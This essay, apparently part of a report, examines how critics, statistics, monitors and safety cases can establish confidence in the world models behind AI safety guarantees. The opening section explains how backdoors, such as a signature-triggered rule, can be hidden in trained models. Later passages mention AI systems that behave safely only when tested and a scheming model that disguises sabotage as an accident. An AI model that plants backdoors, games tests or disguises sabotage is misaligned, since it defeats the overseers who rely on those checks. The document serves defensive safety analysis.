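Unlike an obfuscated argument, where neither side knows where the error is, a backdoor is a flaw that its author knows about and has hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and others proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a machine-learning model can hide a flaw that no efficient test will find.

One of their methods uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the car example, the author could train a neural network to predict stopping distances and then add a hidden rule. If the last digits of the input values form a valid signature, the network predicts that the car stops in time, even if it wouldn't. In all other cases it predicts as before. A critic could run the network billions of times and never see a difference, because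 finding an input that triggers the rule would require forging a signature. An AI planner with the key could slightly adjust the numbers in a dangerous plan so that the world model predicts the car will stop in time.

A critic who can read the program might notice the signature check, since a braking model doesn't need one. But Goldwasser and others also built backdoors, for certain simple kinds of neural network, that stay hidden from someone who can inspect the whole trained model. The trainer uses specially prepared numbers where the training method calls for random ones, and the resulting model looks like an honestly trained one. This rules out a general method that would find all backdoors by inspection, though it doesn't prove that every large network can hide one so well.

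Because critics can't be expected to find every backdoor, a safety process can put the burden of proof on the author, who must submit a model in a form that others can check. For the world model, that means readable equations or code instead of a trained network, with a source for each number and a proof that the calculations are correct. If the author can't supply these, the model fails, even if no critic has found a flaw. Similarly, in prover-estimator debate, whoever makes an obfuscated argument loses when neither side can locate the error.

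If the author can't replace a network, an auditor could supply the random numbers for its training and then repeat the training. This would block backdoors that depend on the trainer's choice of those numbers, but not ones hidden in the training data.

Readable code can also hide flaws, for example in a table of 10,000 fitted values that nobody can trace to a measurement. And a car still needs neural networks to recognise obstacles in camera images. The world model's author can treat such a network as untrustworthy by assuming that the camera system could miss any obstacle at any moment. The proof would then cover a backdoor in the network as well as ordinary mistakes, but it would succeed only if the car had another way to detect obstacles, such as radar, that didn't depend on the same network.

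## How much confidence is justified when critics find nothing?

A world model may still contain a flaw that no critic has noticed, even if anyone can read it and every number has a source. When critics search and find nothing, the people who will rely on the model have to decide how likely such a flaw is.

### The case against testing

Dalrymple and colleagues propose formal guarantees partly because they think testing can't provide them. Red teams, which attack a system to expose its failures, can find examples of unsafe behaviour but may miss serious ones. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

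Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, Dalrymple and colleagues would infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. Even in unchanged traffic the evidence is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of passing that test. And an AI system could detect that it is being tested and behave safely only then.

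A critic's search for flaws in a world model is a kind of test, and like other tests it can miss a serious flaw. The framework's advocates answer that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that theirs are at least explicit. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that with better engineering theory the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

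Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers list the threats that worry them and ask directly whether each is real.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson expects formal verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the landing software, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the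 failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

The sceptics are right that the problem has moved, but it has also become smaller. The verifier covers every case inside the model, such as every braking value from 4 to 7 m/s², so critics can focus on whether the range is right and what the model leaves out. Their search still can't prove that nothing is wrong, so its result has to be a probability.

### What silence is worth

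Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a world model has a serious flaw, and a critic finds 80 per cent of such flaws. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have a flaw and the critic catches 240 of them. That leaves 60 flawed models among the 760 that pass, so a model that passes still has a 7.9 per cent chance of having a serious flaw.

In general, if q is the chance of a flaw beforehand, r is each critic's recall and k critics miss flaws independently, the chance that a flaw remains is

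$$\frac{q(1-r)^k}{q(1-r)^k + (1-q)}.$$

If critics miss flaws independently of one another, adding critics appears to greatly reduce the chance that they all miss the same flaw. The table compares this assumption with a case in which each critic still finds 80 per cent of all flaws, but 10 per cent of flaws are invisible to every critic.

| Critics who find nothing | Independent misses | 10% of flaws invisible to all |
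|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 4.2% |
| Any number | approaches 0% | never below 4.1% |

When some flaws are invisible to every critic, the third critic adds almost nothing and a hundredth critic would add even less. The right-hand column is closer to what experiments have found. The six language models together missed 16.7 per cent of planted errors. If they found nothing, there would still be a 6.7 per cent chance of a flaw, even if real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones.

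The starting figure of 30 per cent matters just as much. In the study of 135 AI-written game models, 107 failed to match their references. If that were the rate of serious flaws, there would still be a 43 per cent chance of one after a critic with 80 per cent recall found nothing. Many of those mismatches were probably harmless, so the true rate of serious flaws should be lower, but an operator who has never measured an author's error rate has no good reason to start at 30 per cent.

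A demanding target also requires almost perfect critics. For a clean result to lower the probability of a serious flaw from 30 per cent to one in 1,000, the critics together could miss only about 0.23 per cent of serious flaws. An operator who wanted 95 per cent confidence that they were this good would have to plant about 1,280 flaws, and the critics would have to find them all.

### Estimating what the critics missed

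Planting flaws is the most direct way to measure recall, and it can also keep critics motivated. Suppose critics find 40 of 50 planted flaws and 12 real ones. Their estimated recall is 80 per cent, so the model probably had about 12/0.8 = 15 real flaws, of which three remain. With only 50 planted flaws, though, the true recall could be anywhere from about 66 to 90 per cent. In the earlier example, the chance of a remaining flaw would then be between 4 and 13 per cent.

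This estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones. If critics find only 40 per cent of the real flaws, the model had 30 real flaws, and 18 remain. The critics' score on the seeded flaws would be the same either way, so it can't be used to detect this error.

Capture-recapture needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. For reviewers, *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) uses three numbers: A and B, the flaws that each reviewer found, and C, the flaws that both found. The standard estimate of the total is

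$$N = \frac{A \times B}{C}.$$

Suppose one critic finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second critic found 12 of the first one's 20, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all flaws. Its 15 flaws would then be 60 per cent of a total of 25. Together the two critics have found 23, so about two would remain.

The method works for a single document, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes, provided that someone records who found what. However, two reviewers are probably too few, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four.

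The simple formula also assumes that critics work independently and that all flaws are equally easy for a given critic to find. Suppose each critic has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of a model's 20 easy flaws and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of its 20 hard ones. On average, each of two critics finds 20 flaws, and about 16.4 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 24.4, which suggests that less than one flaw remains unfound. About 16 actually remain, nearly all of them hard. The overlap is large because both critics found most of the easy flaws.

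*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of the method, depending on whether flaws differ in difficulty and whether testers differ in skill. The jackknife, a version that allows for hard flaws, takes the number of flaws found and adds a share of those that only one critic found. With two critics the share is half, which gives a total of about 27 in this example, better than 24.4 but still far below 40. No version can count flaws that every critic is certain to miss, because those flaws never appear in the data. Capture-recapture also gives no useful estimate when critics find no flaws, since A, B and C are then zero, so an operator would have to apply it to an earlier round, before the repairs.

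A third source of evidence is the discovery rate. If successive rounds of equal effort find 8, 4, 2 and 1 flaws, this suggests that about one more remains. But the numbers would also fall if the critics were running out of flaws they could recognise. A new kind of critic can then raise the rate again, as better AI tools seem to have done for the curl project. In software inspections, fitting curves to discovery data has also been less accurate than capture-recapture.

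Bishop and Bloomfield avoid fitting a curve by calculating a worst case. If a system starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after a time t in use is at most

$$\lambda \le \frac{N}{e\,t},$$

where e is about 2.718. The reason is that a fault that causes frequent failures will probably have shown itself, and someone will have removed it, while a fault that almost never causes a failure adds little to the rate. The worst fault is in between, with an average of one failure in time t, and it contributes 1/(et). For a car with ten initial faults and 10,000 hours of driving, the limit is one failure in about 2,700 hours.

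The bound needs a believable value for N, and it assumes that engineers remove each fault when it first causes a failure and that conditions stay the same. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that violations of these assumptions may matter little in the long run. But driving in July won't expose a fault that appears only on ice. The bound also falls slowly. With ten initial faults, it would take about 3.7 million hours to reach one failure per million hours.

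### Are many objections good or bad news?

Suppose critics found ten serious flaws last week, the author repaired them all, and this week the critics find nothing. This could be reassuring, because ten flaws are gone, or worrying, because an author who made ten serious mistakes may have made others. Which reaction is right depends on whether we are more uncertain about how error-prone the author is or about how good the critics are at finding flaws.

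If the critics' recall is known to be 80 per cent, the number of objections is mainly evidence of how careful the author is. Suppose careful authors leave an average of 2 flaws and careless ones an average of 20, with the number of flaws following a Poisson distribution in each case. After one search and repair, a careful author's model has 0.4 flaws left on average and a careless author's has 4. Ten upheld objections almost certainly mean the author is careless, in which case the chance that at least one flaw remains is 98 per cent. A single upheld objection suggests a careful author, for whom that chance is 33 per cent. If a second round by equally good critics with independent blind spots found nothing, the careless author's average would fall to 0.8, still twice the careful author's average after one round.

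The conclusion reverses if the author's record is well known but the critics' skill is not. If an author's models nearly always contain about 12 flaws and the critics find 11, about one remains. If they find only three, about nine remain, and the short list of objections mostly shows that the critics are weak.

Neither calculation accounts for repairs that create new flaws, such as the gentler braking that broke the 25-metre rule. An operator can't tell from the number of objections in one contest whether the author was bad or the critics were good, so the operator needs both sides' records from past contests.

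### Claiming little from a clean record

A system's record in use or in realistic trials provides further evidence. Bayesian inference can combine that record with earlier beliefs, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

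Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review a basic case. Let b be the highest acceptable probability of failure per run, and g a stricter target that the engineers aimed for. The assessor is willing to say only that the system meets g with probability θ. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at g, where a good system is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above b, where an unacceptable system is most likely to produce one. After n runs without a failure, confidence that the system meets b is therefore at least

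$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 70 per cent confident (θ) that a system fails at most once in 100,000 runs (g), and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000 (b). After 10,000 runs without a failure, the assessor can claim 85 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than b. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 41,600 clean runs.

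The same formula shows what critics contribute. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model without a serious flaw meets the stricter target. If one critic with 80 per cent recall finds nothing, θ rises from 70 to 92.1 per cent, and the number of clean runs needed for 99 per cent confidence falls by nearly 18,000, to about 23,800. Critics and trials therefore work best together, especially if critics look for hazards too rare to appear in the trials.

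Some assessors prefer to ask whether a system has no faults at all. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines perfection as never failing in a specific environment, and applies the idea to systems simple enough that they might achieve it. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines the probability that software is fault-free with evidence about failures.

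Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a system is perfect, and its failure rate if it isn't perfect is unknown. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is at least 91 per cent, whatever that failure rate is. After 100,000 clean runs, this minimum rises to 98.7 per cent. The worst case behind the 91 per cent figure is a system that fails about once in 12,700 runs. Such a system has a fair chance of passing the trial but still fails often enough to be dangerous afterwards, whereas a much worse system would have failed already.

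*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases in general and stresses that their conservatism is relative. The most pessimistic assumptions for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another, and a wrong statistical model can make a "conservative" answer too optimistic.

Independence between runs is the most important assumption. A car may make several mistakes in a row in snow and complete thousands of similar trips in good weather without meeting anything difficult. When Salako and Zhao allowed for doubt about independence, they found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually become less confident as clean runs accumulate. Runs so alike that each repeats the last would also produce a very long clean record. In some cases, a record with a few failures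 supports more confidence than a perfect one.

The method also can't count a thousand failed attacks by critics as a thousand clean runs. The runs have to reflect the conditions in which people will use the system, but critics choose their cases deliberately and may all miss the same ones.

### From doubt about the model to the guarantee

A proof limits the probability of failure only if its model is right, so the total risk also depends on the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a collision to one in a million, but there is a 7.9 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw. If such a flaw could make a collision certain, the strongest justified claim is that the risk is at most about 7.9 per cent, and tightening the proven limit to one in a billion would barely lower that figure.

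Serious flaws in expensive safety assessments are not rare enough to ignore. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that costly analyses supporting claims of very low accident risk are "so often wrong", and that the problem it discusses isn't dishonesty.

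The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues deals with errors that can arise at any of n steps, each with a probability of at most ε. With ε at 0.0001 and n at 10,000, it is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

A car that makes ten decisions per second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Raising the bound to 99 per cent over that time would require an ε of about one in a million. The bound is pessimistic because a wrong prediction often does no harm, but the critics' failure to find flaws could hardly justify so small an ε on its own.

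The 7.9 per cent from the audit is the chance that the model has a lasting flaw, such as the missing van. It is the wrong value for ε because it isn't a new risk at every step. If a lasting flaw is the only concern, the bound is 92.1 per cent however long the car drives. If the model can also go wrong with a probability of 0.0001 at each step, the bound for 10,000 steps is 0.921 × 0.37, or about 34 per cent.

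Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Over 100 steps, the example's bound for step-by-step errors is 99 per cent. Over 100 such periods, or 10,000 steps, the bound is again about 37 per cent (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Short periods reduce the total risk only if something happens between them, such as a comparison with new data that leads the author to correct the model.

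### What run-time monitoring adds

A run-time monitor makes that comparison continuously. If it catches 90 per cent of the model's errors in time, and the backup controller then keeps the car safe, the effective ε in the last example falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, and the bound for 10,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the errors raises the bound to 99 per cent.

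A monitor that checks the model while the car is driving would have a larger effect on errors of this kind than any improvement in the critics discussed so far. The guarantee was always conditional on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks part of that condition. Using one is therefore consistent with having a guarantee, although some sceptics argue that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor.

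The backup has to be safe under weaker assumptions than the main system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup must bring the car to a safe state. The backup also must not depend on the same mistake. If it brakes at 7 m/s² in response to every surprise, a false alarm will cause the van to hit the car.

A monitor also does little about lasting flaws like the missing van. If there is a 7.9 per cent chance of a flaw that the monitor can't detect, the bound is only about 91 per cent, even with the 99 per cent monitor.

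Measuring how many errors a monitor catches is difficult. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a car in which a checker either allows the main system's plan or intervenes, and a fallback can take over. In their illustrative log, the checker makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed alarms. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor couldn't tell whether the car had braked unnecessarily four times or failed to respond to danger four times. They show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

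An error rate calculated from the full log can also be misleading. Two missed alarms in 50,000 decisions is a rate of 0.004 per cent, but most of those decisions probably involved no danger. If only 100 of them required an intervention, the checker missed 2 per cent of those, and the calculation above should use the 2 per cent figure.

When the checker intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe stop doesn't show that the car needed to stop. Analysts have to reconstruct that outcome from data recorded before the intervention, often by simulating what the car and other road users would have done. That simulation is another world model, so critics should examine it before anyone relies on the checker's score.

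## How does this compare with red teams and independent review in safety engineering?

Engineers asked outsiders to check simulations, requirements and safety arguments long before AI systems could. But people use "red-teaming" and "independent review" for several practices, some of which don't involve examining the model a safety claim depends on.

### What each kind of reviewer attacks

Military red teams play the enemy and look for ways to defeat a plan. Security red teams try to break through an organisation's defences. In NASA's Independent Verification and Validation programme, people outside the project teams check the software for important missions. Verification means checking whether the software meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether those are the right requirements. Independent safety assessors, common in the British defence and rail industries, examine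 a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Red teams at AI companies mostly try to make a language model misbehave, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a weapon.

| Practice | What it attacks | What it might find in the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security red team | A plan or a defence | A way to send false signals to the brakes |
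| Independent verification and validation | Software and its requirements | No requirement to avoid rear collisions |
| Independent safety assessment | The safety case | Brake tests that don't support the claim about wet roads |
| AI developer's red team | The system's behaviour | An obstacle that the camera software ignores |
| Contest between author and critics | The world model and specification | The missing van |

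Validation and safety assessment can cover the world model if the developer has written one down. Red teams may happen to find a false assumption while attacking the real system, but they don't usually work through a list of assumptions. Their tests also depend on assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations, so an assumption about the test environment was false.

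Even a careful reviewer may examine only one of several models. Zou notes that a car's planner, simulator, run-time monitor and safety case may each make different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. The safety case might assume that vans stay ten metres behind the car while the simulator lets them come within five. AI critics are well suited to finding such conflicts because they can compare long documents quickly, and a judge can easily confirm that two numbers conflict.

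### Doubts that the author has to answer

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "the car is safe on public roads", splits it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) warns that people who check a safety case are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, counters this with defeaters, which are stated reasons for doubting part of the case. The case's author has to answer them until no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Eliminative argumentation is a related method in which confidence grows as the author eliminates defeaters. Any that the author can't eliminate stay in the case as residual risks.

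A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it or the step from one to the other. Suppose the safety case says that the car stops within 25 metres on wet roads because it did so in 50 tests. A reviewer could object that:

- the car needs 25.4 metres on a wet slope, so the claim is false
- the measuring equipment was faulty, so the evidence is unreliable
- all 50 tests used new tyres, so they don't show what happens with worn ones.

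The objection about tyres is easy to miss because every statement in the case is true. The author could answer it by testing worn tyres or by limiting the claim to cars with new tyres.

A critic has to show less to raise a defeater than to give a counterexample. "Nobody has tested worn tyres" is a fair objection even if the car would pass the test. In the contest described so far, a critic who alleges a missing variable has to show that it matters, whereas a safety case can require the author to show that it doesn't. Putting the burden on the author is more cautious, but an author who had to disprove every suggestion would never finish. It seems reasonable to do so when a failure could kill someone and the missing test is inexpensive.

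Recording the doubts properly is also important. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They list 16 things a record should cover, including who raised a doubt, what they knew about the subject, which version of the system it concerned and why somebody dismissed it. They have tried the format on two systems but haven't yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

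Recording why an objection was dismissed is especially useful when the system changes. In the first round of the car contest, the author's timing logs disproved an objection about slow reactions. If the developer later installs slower camera software, those logs no longer disprove the objection. A critic with access to the record would know to raise it again.

### Defeaters written by language models

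The first tests of whether language models could write defeaters used early models. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and found the approach promising. Viger, Murphy and colleagues then generated 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam. The cases' developers confirmed 25 per cent of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors.

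One of the better defeaters was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the beam. A critic of a world model should find this kind of assumption.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a later study in which eight practitioners added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their safety cases. People alone found about 23 per cent of the defeaters in that study, and the language model alone found about 30 per cent. Eight participants are too few for precise figures, but the result supports using both people and a model.

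Only about 5 per cent of the generated defeaters contained irreparable errors. Viger argues that an invented defeater isn't a safety concern because it creates false doubt, not false confidence, and so leads to too much caution. This is true of a single objection that an engineer reviews carefully, but as the curl project found, false objections can use up reviewers' time and even include recommendations for harmful repairs.

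It is also hard to say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the marks that two experts had given to this set. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it clearly stated the flaw, where the flaw was and why it mattered. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

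where pₒ is the share of defeaters on which the experts agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the cruise-control case, the experts gave the same mark for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest of the six kappas was only 0.44.

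These figures somewhat overstate the experts' disagreement. Both experts gave most of the 75 defeaters the top mark for "why", so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa can be low in that situation even when raters usually agree. Still, if a contest rewarded critics according to one expert's opinion of their objections, the rewards would depend partly on luck.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the marks, with an average F1 score of 0.84. They trained it on defeaters the experts had agreed on, so it is least likely to help with the disputed ones. It also predicts whether a defeater is specific and relevant, not whether it is correct. For example, "The van follows at nine metres" would be just as specific even if every van kept 20 metres away.

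The most sceptical assessment is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers (Graydon and Lehman, 2025). They surveyed 14 works and found that only eight had tested whether the language models were effective. Six of those eight compared a model's output with arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But the human-written examples had appeared in papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been reproducing their training data. Most of the examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

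Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown the approach to work. They also argue that the thinking is the hard part, so automating the writing may save little, and that supervising a language model is a separate task that people may do badly. They propose comparing language models with a printed checklist, which is a good test because a checklist might help engineers just as much if the models mostly reproduce common kinds of defeater. The study with eight practitioners partly answers them, since engineers used new defeaters in their own safety cases, but it had no checklist group.

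These tests mostly required individual objections. In November 2025, *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reported that no approach yet used language models to automate the review of a whole safety case.

### An outside review of an AI safety case

People have reviewed at least one such case for an AI system in detail. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked these abilities.

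*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case with Assurance 2.0. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. They had little contact with DeepMind and were unsure whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

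The reviewers' most basic objection was that the case included no model of the system or its surroundings. It left unclear whether "the AI" meant only the language model or also the tools and memory connected to it. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a small research team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. Without that information, nobody can judge how much harm the system could do. An AI critic that only looked for errors in the text could easily miss this kind of omission.

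They also searched for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

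The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could answer that colleagues would be more likely to notice deliberate sabotage. But a scheming system could try to make sabotage look like an accident, and the published case doesn't rule this out.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

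The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps from published documents alone. It doesn't show that Assurance 2.0 was the reason they found them, because no second team reviewed the same case without it, and one of the method's developers took part. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns, then discussed them, so that the first person to speak didn't set the direction for everyone. This would be easy to copy in any contest, and AI critics should file their first objections before seeing one another's.

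### Does organised opposition improve decisions?

Psychologists have studied two ways of arranging disagreement. In devil's advocacy, one person criticises a plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group then compares the two. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that both methods improved group performance in earlier research, compared with expert advice that nobody challenged. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't.

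These findings support the basic idea of a contest, but the experiments were mostly short exercises with little at stake for the participants. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of teams and found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. Poor performance may cause the disagreement, so this doesn't prove that disagreement does harm. But it does suggest that opposition is more useful as a limited step with clear rules than as permanent conflict.

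Real differences of opinion may also matter. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when members preferred different options before the discussion. Two copies of the same language model with opposite instructions are more like a devil's advocate than two people who really disagree, which is another reason to choose critics from different developers.

Most of the contests described so far resemble devil's advocacy, because the critic attacks a model without building another. Dialectical inquiry suggests also having a second AI system write its own world model of the car without seeing the first. If the second model included traffic behind the car, comparing the two would reveal that the first left out the van, even if nobody reading the first had thought of it.

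Software inspection provides evidence from ordinary engineering work. In the formal method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, each member of a small team studies a design or program alone, then the team meets to go through it in detail before anyone tests it. Published results vary widely, but companies have often reported that inspections found more than half of the known defects.

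Reported inspection yields count only known defects. Suppose an inspection finds 60 defects and later testing finds 20 more. The reported yield is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. If another 40 defects are never found, the true yield is 50 per cent. Inspection yields are therefore closer to an upper limit on recall than to a measurement of it. They also depend on reviewers reading the document, which doesn't always happen.

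### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the accident dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The aircraft's completed safety case had passed review the year before.

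Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. His summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The project team later rated the fatal fire hazard as "Tolerable".

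The fire hazard was on the list all along, as H73. In contest terms, a critic had raised the objection but nobody had properly settled it. More critics would probably have added items to a list that the people in charge weren't reading. Finding more of the hazards would have helped less than a rule against approving the aircraft while a possibly catastrophic hazard was still "Open".

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record can justify some confidence, but Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct on another Nimrod burst in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on.

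*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base took no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed. One of Haddon-Cave's wider criticisms of military safety cases was that audits checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was right. A public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard similar complaints several years earlier. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them shorter and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them.

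| What went wrong with the Nimrod | A rule for contests that would address it |
|---|---|
| Serious hazards were still open at approval | An open objection about a serious harm blocks approval |
| The independent adviser didn't read the reports | The judge gives reasons for each decision, and someone audits a sample |
| Crews and engineers had no part in the work | People who use and maintain the system review its assumptions |
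| Audits checked only the process | Reviewers test some of the claims themselves |
| People assumed that the aircraft was safe | Critics earn rewards for showing that it isn't |
| The case went on a shelf | Every incident or change of design reopens the contest |

One disaster can't show how often reviews fail, and investigators who know about a fire will see the warning signs more easily than people did at the time. But the missing conditions were fairly basic. A review would fail in any industry if nobody read the work or followed up on the dangerous items.

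### How AI critics differ from human reviewers

AI critics could remove some of the weaknesses in the review of the Nimrod safety case. A program can send every page to a critic and block approval until every serious item is resolved. But people could still approve a long list of AI-written objections without reading it. Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod project team had "outsourced its thinking", and AI critics would make that easier.

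| | Outside human reviewers | AI critics |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Can come from another organisation, but may hope for the developer's next contract | Have no career to protect, but the developer may choose, train and instruct them |
| Access | Can visit a site and question staff, but may wait a long time for confidential files | Can work inside the developer's computers, but see only what someone supplies |
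| Domain knowledge | Can know how people really use and maintain a system | Have broad knowledge from published sources, but may lack unwritten local knowledge |
| Cost | Months of expert time for a thorough review | Little for each search, but people may have to check the objections |
| Accountability | Can lose a job, a licence or a reputation | A person or company has to answer for their mistakes |
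| Authority to stop a project | A regulator can refuse approval | None, unless people grant it |

Engineering standards commonly distinguish three kinds of independence. Technical independence means reviewers do their own analysis, managerial independence means they choose what to examine, and financial independence means the developer can't cut their budget. A developer who picks the AI critic, writes its instructions and limits its computing time controls its analysis, scope and budget. An outside organisation could take over these decisions while the critic still ran on the developer's computers, which would protect trade secrets. This might also ease the access problem Barrett and colleagues faced, as long as the critic could ask for missing documents and report any refusal.

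AI review differs most from the old practice in cost. Thorough human review is expensive, so it often happens once, near the end, when changes are difficult. Four person-months of work would be far too much to repeat after every change to the car's speed or braking. AI critics can search again after each repair, so review can begin with the first draft.

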